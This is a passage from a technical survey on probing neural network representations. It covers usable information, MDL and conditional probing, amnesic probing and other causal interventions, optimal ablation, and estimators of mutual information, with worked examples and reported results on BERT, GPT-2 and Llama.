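The definition of usable information requires that predictors can ignore their input. If a predictor in V outputs some set of probabilities for one z, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every input. Access to Z therefore can't make the best prediction worse, so I_V is never negative. Linear probes meet this requirement, since setting their weights to zero leaves a constant output. The notation includes an arrow because usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction, as some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

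If V can also state how common each label is, H_V(C) equals H(C), and

I_V(Z→C) = I(Z;C) − KL(p‖q)

where q is the best predictor in V. The KL divergence was an estimation error in the previous section, but here it is the information that V cannot extract. Since it is never negative, usable information is at most the mutual information. The two are equal if V contains the true probabilities p(c|z).

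Usable information can exceed mutual information if the predictors in V can't output the label's base rates. For example, if a label is "yes" half the time and the predictors can only assign 99% probability to "yes" or 99% to "no", their loss without Z is 3.33 bits. If Z determines the label, the loss falls to 0.01 bits, so the usable information is 3.31 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of entropy. Linear probes with a constant term avoid this problem because they can output the base rates. For numerical labels, Xu and colleagues show that R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, is also a form of usable information once multiplied by the label's variance. This quantity isn't bounded by mutual information either, because changing the label's unit from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 without changing the mutual information.

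Computation can create usable information. If V contains ordinary language-processing programs, they can extract almost nothing about the plans from the encrypted messages but a great deal from the decrypted ones. Decryption adds no usable information if the predictors in V could have done it themselves. Similarly, a layer of a network can create information that a linear probe can use, which helps explain why probes improve with depth in many studies.

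Limiting V also makes estimation easier. Suppose every log-probability that V gives lies between −B and B, and a researcher finds the best predictors for a sample of N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error in the estimated usable information is then at most

4R_N + 2B · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well V can fit random noise in N examples. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is smaller for simpler families. The guarantee is loose for samples of ordinary size. If the predictors never give a label a probability below 1/128, the second term alone is 0.38 bits with 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, and 0.04 bits with a million.

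### A concept that linear probes cannot use

Suppose Z consists of two activations, each set to +1 or −1 by its own fair coin flip, and C is "yes" if the signs agree. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Z determines C, so I(Z;C) is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b and converts it into a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score is equally often b + (w₁ + w₂) or b − (w₁ + w₂) when the signs agree, and equally often b + (w₁ − w₂) or b − (w₁ − w₂) when they differ, so its average is b in both cases. The log loss is convex in the score, so spreading scores around their average can only raise the average loss. The best linear probe therefore has weights of zero and always gives "yes" a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, so the linear usable information is 0.

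But a linear rule can still beat chance. A rule that answers "yes" only when z₁ + z₂ is greater than 1 is right for three of the four equally likely points and wrong only when both signs are negative. Its "yes" is always right and its "no" is right two times in three, so its output conveys 0.31 bits about C. The linear probe can't match this because it would have to give three of the points the same score and the fourth a higher one, but a linear score that is equal at three corners of a square is also equal at the fourth. Zero usable information therefore means that a linear probe can't beat chance on log loss, though it can on accuracy. If V contained threshold rules with a fitted probability on each side, the usable information would be 0.31 bits. If the network's next layer multiplied the two activations, a linear probe on that layer could extract the full bit.

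*Quantized Reverse Probing* has an example with a similar layout. The representations of red and blue squares and circles form four tight clusters, and no straight line separates the colours. The paper puts a linear probe's accuracy on colour at 50%, although a line that cut off one cluster would get 75% if the clusters were equally large. Its own method predicts in the other direction, from the full list of concepts to the cluster, using a linear predictor. "Red" and "square" together identify one cluster, so the method finds the structure that the colour probe misses. The method still limits what counts as extractable, because it reduces each vector to a cluster number and requires the predictor to be linear.

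### Counting the cost of the probe

The definition of usable information does not specify which predictors V should contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) allows a large probe but penalizes its complexity. In its setup, Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, this would take a number of bits equal to the probe's total cross-entropy. Since Bob does not have the probe, Alice also has to convey it to him somehow.

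In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and they both train identical probes on these. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next labels, up to 0.2% of the dataset, and they both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The code is short if a probe can learn the task from few examples. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. This code is short if a simple probe is enough.

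Voita and Titov tested both codes on parts of speech and on the random word tags that Hewitt and Liang had used as a control. On ELMo's bottom layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. But the variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code needed 173 and 302. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe settings tested, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' point that Z contains the random tags too. But a probe needs more weights or more examples to extract them.

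Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights of ELMo's upper layers with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy on a second dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the variational code grew by almost a third, from 209 to 273 kilobits. However, code length depends on the size of the dataset. With more examples, the bits needed to describe the probe matter less because they are spread over more labels, so one representation can look worse than another on a small dataset but better on a large one.

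### What a representation adds to a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues use linear probes to measure what Z adds to a baseline B, such as a fixed vector for each word. With unlimited predictors, probing Z and B separately and subtracting B's score from Z's gives the conditional mutual information, as long as Z determines B. With limited predictors, the difference can understate what Z adds, because Z can contain new information about C while making the information in B harder to extract. For example, a representation that encodes the parts of speech only of ambiguous words would do worse than the word vectors, although it contains the information they lack.

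The solution, conditional probing, is to train one probe on B and Z together and another on B and a vector of zeros:

I_V(Z→C|B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,Z)

The first probe can always use B alone, so the true value is never negative. The comparison of BERT with fastText in the previous section lacked this safeguard, and its estimated gain was negative in six languages.

Measured by subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer adds 0.20 bits about parts of speech to the word vectors, and its second layer adds 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information that seemed to disappear between the layers was therefore already in the word vectors. Hewitt and colleagues also found that in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, information about parts of speech that the word vectors lacked lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

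But the conditional score can fall because the data became less informative, even if the representation is no worse. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for the total weight, using the studies' sampling variances as the baseline. When sampling noise made up a larger part of the variation in the data, the representation's gain in R² over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gain available from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop in the score reflected the less informative data.

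### Probes built like parts of the model

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* takes V from the network itself. Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract should have exactly the same form as the component. An attention head in BERT multiplies the vector of word i by a matrix K and the vector of word j by a matrix Q, then turns the product (Kzᵢ)·(Qzⱼ) into a weight for that pair. The probe uses the same formula with newly trained matrices. It scores a possible syntax tree by multiplying the weights of its links, then divides that score by the sum of the scores of all possible trees to get a probability.

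The amount of information extracted depends on the form of the probe. When Pimentel and colleagues forced the two matrices to be equal, as in earlier work on syntax probes, the best result for English syntax trees fell from 28.0 bits to 23. The probe also extracted much less information from an untrained network. So training had made more syntactic information extractable by attention heads, even though it could not have added mutual information.

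Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, used a language model's own output layer as the predictor. This method, known as the logit lens, converts a vector from an earlier layer directly into probabilities for the next word, skipping the layers in between. They measured usable information about answers contained in an accompanying passage, which sometimes contradicted what the model had learned in training. In one example, the passage supported the answer "Google", which was the most likely answer at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

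In Llama models, usable information about the answer was generally higher in some middle layers than in the last one. Yuan and colleagues then multiplied the vector at a chosen layer by five, which raised Llama2-7B's score on a set of such questions from 54.3 to 75.0. Taking the answer from the best layer, without changing any vectors, raised the score to 70.8, which was most of the improvement. However, the logit lens is a single fixed predictor that can't ignore its input, an option that Xu and colleagues' definition requires. A low value at an early layer may only mean that the answer is encoded there in a form the output layer can't decode.

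### Who chooses the family?

Supporters of mutual information can reply that a usable-information score depends partly on the researcher's choice of V. In the XOR example, the usable information was 0, 0.31 or 1 bit depending on the family, and nothing about Z determines which is right. There is also no obvious way to rank families by simplicity. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough, so the number of layers does not measure ease of extraction.

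*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". Some researchers dislike any such dependence. Pimentel and Cotterell quote Gallistel and King, who found it "deeply unsettling" to define information by what a subject believes. Usable information is less subjective than the measure they had in mind. Its predictors may be limited, but their loss is averaged over the actual labels, so false beliefs make the score worse. Pimentel and Cotterell's own measure also depends on the choice of learner and its initial beliefs. If the truth is not among the possibilities the learner considers, their measure approaches the usable information for that set of possibilities as the amount of data grows.

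Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a network represents a concept, and they deliberately don't say which V is correct. This is reasonable as long as researchers state V with every score and compare only scores that share it. It works less well for ranking networks, because a different V could reverse the order.

One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to limit the predictor's computing time instead of its form. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to measure how much structure an observer can learn from a dataset. Their example is a strong pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random to every algorithm that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time without the key, whatever its design. The researcher still has to choose the time limit, and the measure describes whole datasets, not a concept in Z.

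The purpose of the test often largely determines the choice of V. For an engineer who wants to know what information the next layer can extract, that layer defines V. But if the worry is that an outsider could recover people's gender from stored vectors, V has to include every probe the outsider could train, so finding nothing with a linear probe is little reassurance.

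## The view that a concept counts only if the model uses it

Even if V matches the next layer exactly, that layer may not extract a concept that it could extract. According to a third view, a concept helps to explain a model only if the model's behaviour depends on it, and testing for this dependence requires intervening on Z.

Much of the support for this view comes from how much more information Z contains than the model's answer conveys. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" A yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit about the picture. But in one of the models, LLaVA-7B, linear probes on the best layer identified the shape of the object in question every time and its colour 81% of the time, compared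 with 12% by chance. They also estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.66, compared with 2.00 for a baseline.

The two highest logits (the scores a model gives to possible next words) were in effect the scores for "yes" and "no", and a probe on these got the colour right only 14% of the time. With 30 to 40 logits, it was right 78% of the time. So whether information reaches the output depends on how many logits one examines. Information missing from the answer may also have helped to produce it. For example, a model presumably has to check colours to find a blue sphere, even though one can infer little about those colours from the answer "yes".

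Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar gap for whether an answer is correct. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right one, then averaged the differences to get a concept direction. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choosing answers by Llama-3.1-8B's own probabilities was right 28.7% of the time, while choosing the answer furthest along the direction was right 80.4% of the time.

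Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the representations contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its outputs. But the direction was fitted to fifty labelled TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gap may come from learning what kind of answer this test marks as correct. In three smaller models, a direction fitted to science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45. The science direction also didn't help choose among a model's own free-form answers to trivia questions (35.3% correct with it, 36.0% without).

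### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for Z to represent C. Z must carry information about C, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for Z to misrepresent C on some input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

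The two criteria help show where the three views disagree. Only the first criterion matters to people who equate encoding with mutual information or who prefer usable information, though the latter apply it with a limited family of probes. The third view adds the second criterion, that the model uses the concept.

The possibility of error matters because mutual information doesn't measure whether a label is correct. Suppose a network stored "verb" for every noun and "noun" for every verb. This swap is reversible, so I(Z;C) would be the same as if every label were right. The labels would be wrong only for a later layer that treats words labeled "verb" as verbs and words labeled "noun" as nouns.

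Harding gives a test for each criterion. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe and checks whether its loss is low enough to guarantee a minimum amount of mutual information. To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about C, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the output gets worse. To test for error, the researcher moves Z towards the true label and checks whether the output improves. For example, suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing Z until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

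The test for use needs a definition of "reduces the information about C", and nobody knows exactly how the later layers read Z. Harding therefore uses a set of successful probes that could plausibly stand in for them. An intervention a, which turns z into a(z), must make every such probe g less certain:

H(g(a(z))) > H(g(z))

For any other property B, it must leave the predictions of the corresponding probes g_B nearly unchanged:

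KL(g_B(z) ‖ g_B(a(z))) ≈ 0

Nobody can check every probe and every property, so real experiments only approximate this test.

### Amnesic probing

The best-known approximation is amnesic probing. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict C from Z. If C has two values, the classifier has one list of weights, θ, and computes the score θ·z plus a constant. The projection

P = I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²

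deletes the part of z that lies along θ. The weights then have nothing to work with, because

θ·(Pz) = θ·z − (θ·θ)(θ·z)/‖θ‖² = 0

The concept may still be predictable from other directions. The researcher therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects out its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The researcher then passes the projected vectors to the rest of the model and measures how its predictions change.

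Deleting any large part of Z could harm the model, so the control is to delete the same number of random directions. Removing the concept counts as evidence that the model uses it only if the removal does more harm than the control.

*Amnesic Probing* applied the method to six linguistic properties, using the 768-number vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. BERT could see the words it was predicting and got 94% of them right. The table gives accuracies in percent:

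| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
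| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases well above chance, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.871) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on behaviour, and concludes that the two are unrelated.

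The phrase boundaries support this conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The properties whose removal did the most damage were also exactly those with the most directions removed. Subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions changes the order. Grammatical relations fall from first place to fourth, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 leaves almost nothing to damage. The rank correlation with probe accuracy then rises to 0.58, which is still not significant.

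Even for phrase boundaries, the result applies only to one point in the network and one task. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the paper suggests. When the experiment hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

### Where BERT uses grammatical number

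Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that a model cannot do well without using grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT does this well, so it must use grammatical number somewhere, and they wanted to find out where and in what form.

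Linear probes could extract nearly all the information about a noun's number from its vector at every layer. At the hidden verb's position, they could extract none at first but nearly all of it by the middle layers. Lasri and colleagues then removed number from one position at a time. Removing it from the noun hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to the eighth layer, and removing it from the verb's position hurt only after the ninth. In the last layers, the noun's number was still easy to read from its vector, but BERT no longer needed it there for this task.

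BERT's choices hardly changed when the directions that encode number in verbs were removed from the noun's representation, or when the directions that encode number in nouns were removed from the verb's. So BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, although a single linear probe can read number from both. These results also suggest that the projections did not damage BERT indiscriminately.

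To trace how the information gets from the noun to the verb, they blocked BERT's attention between particular words. Blocking the direct path from the noun to the verb lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Blocking every path out of the noun lowered it by up to 40 points, which means that much of the information must reach the verb through other words.

### Two copies, one of them unused

A small example shows how a concept can be present in an activation without being used. Let C be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z consist of two activations, z₁ and z₂, that both equal C. The model outputs the sign of z₁ and doesn't use z₂. Ablating an activation sets it to 0, and if z₁ is 0, the model outputs a random sign.

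| Ablated | Accuracy of the model | I(Z;C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1 bit |
| z₁ | 50% | 1 bit |
| z₂ | 100% | 1 bit |
| Both | 50% | 0 bits |

Neither mutual information nor accuracy can be worked out from the other. Mutual information is the same in the first three rows because either copy is enough to determine C. Accuracy is the same in the second and fourth rows, although an outsider could recover C perfectly in the second and not at all in the fourth.

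Amnesic probing would correctly show that this model uses C, but might not show which copy it reads. A linear probe that weights both activations equally has the direction (1, 1). Since the copies are identical, projecting out this direction sets both to zero. If the first probe instead read only z₂, projecting out its direction would not change the model's behaviour, and the next probe would then read z₁. A researcher who stopped after the first round would wrongly conclude that the model does not use C.

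### Backups and replacement values

Suppose the model outputs the sign of z₁ + z₂ instead. Setting either activation to 0 leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other is enough to give the right answer. Setting both to 0 reduces accuracy to chance, but testing them one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither.

Later layers can provide this kind of backup in real networks. When Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number from the masked verb's position in BERT's early layers, later layers could recover it from the other words, and BERT's choices were no worse. A lack of effect therefore shows only that the model does not need the information at that point.

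The result also depends on what replaces the deleted value. If z₁ is replaced with +1 instead of 0, the model that adds the activations is right whenever C is +1. When C is −1, the sum is 0 and the model has to guess, so its accuracy is 75%. The two replacements lead to different conclusions about whether the model uses z₁, although neither contains information about the input.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation can do harm. It deletes information the model needs, and it can also insert a misleading value, which they call spoofing. To measure the first with as little as possible of the second, they replace a component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

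a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(X), M(X))

M(X) is the model's normal output, M_a(X) is its output with the component set to a, and the loss L measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the expected losses from constants, and an average is never lower than its smallest member. In the example with the sum, the best constant for z₁ is 0, which gives a loss of zero.

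Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average value, and 17.7% as much as using its value from another random input. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under these common methods was therefore spoofing. Even the best constant may mislead the model slightly. Replacing the output with a constant also removes everything the component contributes, so it tests the importance of the whole component rather than of a single concept.

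### Removing all of a concept and nothing else

Removing a concept without damaging related concepts is harder. As with gender and occupation in the biographies, performance may drop because the removal destroyed other information.

*Amnesic Probing* checks for such damage by restoring the removed label. It adds 32 numbers to each vector to identify the true label, then retrains the output layer. For the 45 parts of speech, this raised word prediction accuracy from 12.3% to 92.7%. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so removing them had also destroyed other information. The test somewhat overstates the recovery, because the same labels and retraining also raised the undamaged model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

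In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems directly. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes or removes the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts unchanged. They used sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door", where the target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). To judge the results, they trained separate probes on data in which the two numbers were independent.

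For a concept with two values, completeness after a removal is 1 − 2δ, where δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and an even split. For an intervention that tries to switch the concept to its other value, completeness is 1 minus the distance from complete certainty in that value. Selectivity is based on how little the probabilities for the other concept move, and reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. All three scores run from 0 to 1. These are the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

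| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it by repeated projection, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it with a different linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches it, using the same classifiers as INLP | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it by following a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
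| PGD | The same, in several steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | The same, with a combination of attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Making an intervention stronger generally made it more complete but less selective. No method was reliable in every layer: the nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. More reliable interventions also tended to have larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, so a small effect may come from an unreliable intervention.

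The low completeness of the two removal methods is hard to interpret. An English noun is either singular or plural, so no real sentence would give BERT a noun vector without grammatical number. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is why their probes, which were trained only on vectors from real sentences, did not give uncertain predictions after a removal. But the model's later layers were not trained on such vectors either, so their behaviour may be just as hard to interpret. Switching "boy" to "boys" avoids part of this problem, because the intended result is a vector that a real sentence could produce.

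### Mutual information under an intervention

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines mutual information with intervention. The method splits each representation into Z∥, the part that lies in a chosen concept subspace, and Z⊥, the remainder. Here C is a property of the next word the model produces, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, so the model's own output probabilities replace the probe.

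I(Z⊥;C) can be above zero even when the split is correct. Guerner and colleagues give an example in which a model produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. Let Z∥ contain the grammatical number, and Z⊥ the choice between the verbs "go" and "walk". This split is correct, but the verb still reveals the number, so I(Z⊥;C) = H₂(0.3) = 0.88 bits. Reducing this to zero would mean deleting the verb as well.

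Their solution is to break the correlation by taking the two parts from different contexts. They draw each part independently, add them together and let the model predict the next word. This gives a new distribution:

q(z∥, z⊥) = p(z∥) · p(z⊥)
q(c|z⊥) = average of p(c | z∥ + z⊥) over z∥ drawn from p(z∥)

I_q is the mutual information calculated from q. In the counterexample, the model now produces a singular verb 70% of the time whichever verb Z⊥ contains, so I_q(Z⊥;C) is zero.

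The same calculation distinguishes the two copies in the earlier example if C is now the sign that the model outputs. Let Z∥ be z₁, which the model uses, and Z⊥ be z₂, which it does not use. Ordinary mutual information is 1 bit for each. When z₁ and z₂ vary independently, the output depends only on z₁, so I_q(Z∥;C) is 1 bit and I_q(Z⊥;C) is 0.

Four ratios describe how good a split is, with 1 as the ideal. W stands for the next word:

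Erasure = 1 − I_q(Z⊥;C) / I(Z;C)
Encapsulation = I_q(Z∥;C) / I(Z;C)
Containment = 1 − I_q(Z∥;W|C) / I(Z;W|C)
Stability = I_q(Z⊥;W|C) / I(Z;W|C)

The first two test whether the concept is missing from the remainder and present in the subspace. The other two test whether the subspace contains little other information about the next word, and whether the remainder keeps that other information.

They used LEACE, a linear erasure method, to find one-dimensional subspaces for verb number in English, grammatical gender in French and four aspects of restaurant reviews, such as food and service. For verb number, erasure was 0.78 in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2, and encapsulation was 0.52 and 0.55. Stability was about 1 in both, so the removal did little other damage. Across all concepts and models, the averages were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability.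 The subspaces therefore captured only part of what the models used. Correlated features may have distorted the subspaces LEACE found, or the models may encode some of the concept nonlinearly, and the ratios can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

Breaking the correlation raised the erasure ratio substantially for some of the restaurant concepts. In one case, the ratio was 0.27 with ordinary mutual information but 0.74 with I_q, which suggests that much of the information left in the remainder was correlated with the concept but had little effect on the model's choice of words.

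Guerner and colleagues also replaced Z∥ with values from singular or plural contexts to control the grammatical number of the next verb. The models chose a verb matching the inserted number almost as often as they had chosen the correct verb before the intervention. The same intervention failed for French gender, where the subspace had captured less of the concept (an encapsulation of 0.34).

Like ablation, this method creates vectors that may match no real input, so its results need a check against changes to the input itself. CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, allows this check because people rewrote each review to change a single aspect, such as food quality, which shows how much that aspect affects a model's rating. Guerner and colleagues compared the effect of these rewrites with the effect of changing the concept inside Z. Their error score is 0 if the two effects point in the same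 direction and 1 if their directions are unrelated. For BERT's five-star ratings, the error was 0.77 when they deleted the LEACE subspace and 0.58 when they replaced its contents. For GPT-2, the errors were 1.00 and 0.99, so neither intervention predicted which way rewriting a review would move the rating.

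## How mutual information is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

Guerner and colleagues could calculate mutual information from the model's own output probabilities, but for most concepts researchers have to estimate it from a sample of vectors and labels. If C is a single label, a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Some other methods don't need a probe, and some work for concepts that are not categories, such as a person's age. Any of these methods can give a badly wrong estimate with no sign that it is wrong.

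### Counting

If both variables are discrete, a researcher can count how often each pair of values occurs and use the frequencies, written p̂, as probabilities:

Î(A;B) = Σ p̂(a,b) · log₂( p̂(a,b) / (p̂(a) · p̂(b)) )

This assumes plenty of examples. In a small sample, chance makes the frequencies uneven, which looks like information. If A has r values, B has s values and the two are independent, the estimate from N examples averages about (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits instead of zero. If A and B have nine values each, that is about 0.05 bits with 900 examples.

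In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a table like this to study whether a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could identify a concept injected into it. They added the direction for one of nine concepts, such as "music" or "death", to the model's activations while it processed the start of a conversation. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model which concept on a numbered list they had injected. They filled the table with the model's probabilities for each number, read from a late layer with the logit lens. Using probabilities avoids the noise from counting single answers.

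They injected each concept equally often, so the mutual information could be at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The answers conveyed 1.66 bits, but only with the best of 24 combinations of prompts. With the paper's main wording, they conveyed 0.61 bits, or 1.05 if the prompt also included a document arguing that language models can introspect. In that last case, the answers were right about 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Consistent errors can also add to mutual information, as in the example of swapped nouns and verbs. For instance, the model answered "death" less often when that was the injected concept (6%) than on average (11%).

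### Bins, noise and nearest neighbours

Counting does not work directly on Z, because exact vectors almost never repeat. One solution is to sort each activation into bins and count the combinations of bins. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that the result approaches the true mutual information as the bins get finer, if it is calculated from the true probabilities. With a finite sample, fine bins fail. Even two bins per activation give BERT's 768 activations 2^768 possible combinations, so nearly every example has its own combination. Each combination then appears with only one label, and the estimate is close to H(C) even if Z contains no information about C.

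Kernel density estimation uses noise instead of bins. *Concept Embedding Models* adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to Z, which turns each example into a small cloud. The overlap between the clouds of examples i and j is

k_ij = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The paper estimates the entropy of Z overall and within each label, then subtracts. Most terms cancel, which leaves

Î(Z;C) = average over i of log₂( average k_ij over examples with the same label as i / average k_ij over all examples )

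The estimate is high if examples lie closer to others with the same label than to those with different labels. It also depends heavily on the noise level σ, falling from H(C) when there is so little noise that each example overlaps only with itself to zero when there is so much that all examples overlap equally. The paper sets σ² to the number of activations divided by 100, to offset the effect of dimension. It presents the result as an upper bound, but the result is the difference between two upper bounds, which is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. With several concepts, the paper estimates the information about each one separately and averages the results, so it does not estimate the information about the whole concept vector.

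A third method, KSG, named after the initials of the three people who published it in 2004, uses distances between examples. Suppose C is the age of a tweet's author. For each example, KSG finds the distance d to the k-th nearest neighbour, where two examples count as close only if both their vectors and their ages are close. It then counts the examples within d in Z alone (n_Z) and in C alone (n_C). If Z and C were independent, the share of examples close in both would be roughly the product of the two separate shares. The estimator measures the departure from this:

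Î(Z;C) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of (ψ(n_Z) + ψ(n_C))

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so each example contributes roughly ln(kN / (n_Z · n_C)). The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KSG assumes that the probability density barely changes between an example and its neighbours. This assumption fails with many dimensions, because even the nearest neighbours are far away. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* that KSG also fails when one variable almost determines the other. This may well happen if a network encodes a concept clearly.

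### Estimators that train a critic

The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network called a critic. The critic gives a score T(z,c) to each pair, and training pushes it to score real pairs higher than pairs made by shuffling the labels. Any critic gives a lower bound, in nats:

I(Z;C) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

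The two sides are equal if T = ln(p(c|z)/p(c)), with or without an added constant.

The second average is the weak point, because a few rare pairs with high scores can dominate it. Suppose a critic has memorised the sample and gives a score of F to every real pair and 0 to every shuffled one. The formula then returns F, which can be any number. But one in N of all possible shuffled pairs might also score F. A sample of N shuffled pairs would miss all of these at least a quarter of the time, and including them would reduce the bound to ln N or less. A variant called SMILE limits the scores in the second average to a fixed range, which makes the estimate steadier but allows it to exceed the true value.

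InfoNCE instead compares each real pair with the other labels in a batch of K pairs:

Î(Z;C) = average over i of ln( e^T(zᵢ,cᵢ) / ((1/K) · Σⱼ e^T(zᵢ,cⱼ)) )

The sum includes the real pair, so the denominator is at least e^T(zᵢ,cᵢ)/K. The fraction is therefore at most K, and the estimate is at most ln K nats, or log₂ K bits. With a batch of 128, InfoNCE can't return more than 7 bits, even if the true value is higher. Some tests of unlearning also use InfoNCE, so their estimates are limited to log₂ K bits too.

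InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information when the true value is below the ceiling. With the best critic, the numerator alone would give the true value. The denominator averages p(cⱼ|zᵢ)/p(cⱼ) over the batch, and for randomly drawn labels this ratio averages 1. But one of the K labels is the real one, whose ratio is usually higher, which raises the denominator and lowers the estimate. This bias disappears only as K goes to infinity. For a balanced yes-or-no label that Z determines completely, the true value is 1 bit, and the best critic gives 0.5 bits with K = 2, 0.90 with K = 8 and 0.99 with K = 128.

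### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos prove that every method with a strong enough guarantee has a similar ceiling. Take any rule that turns N examples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution this number is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then, if N is at least 50, the number is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true mutual information is.

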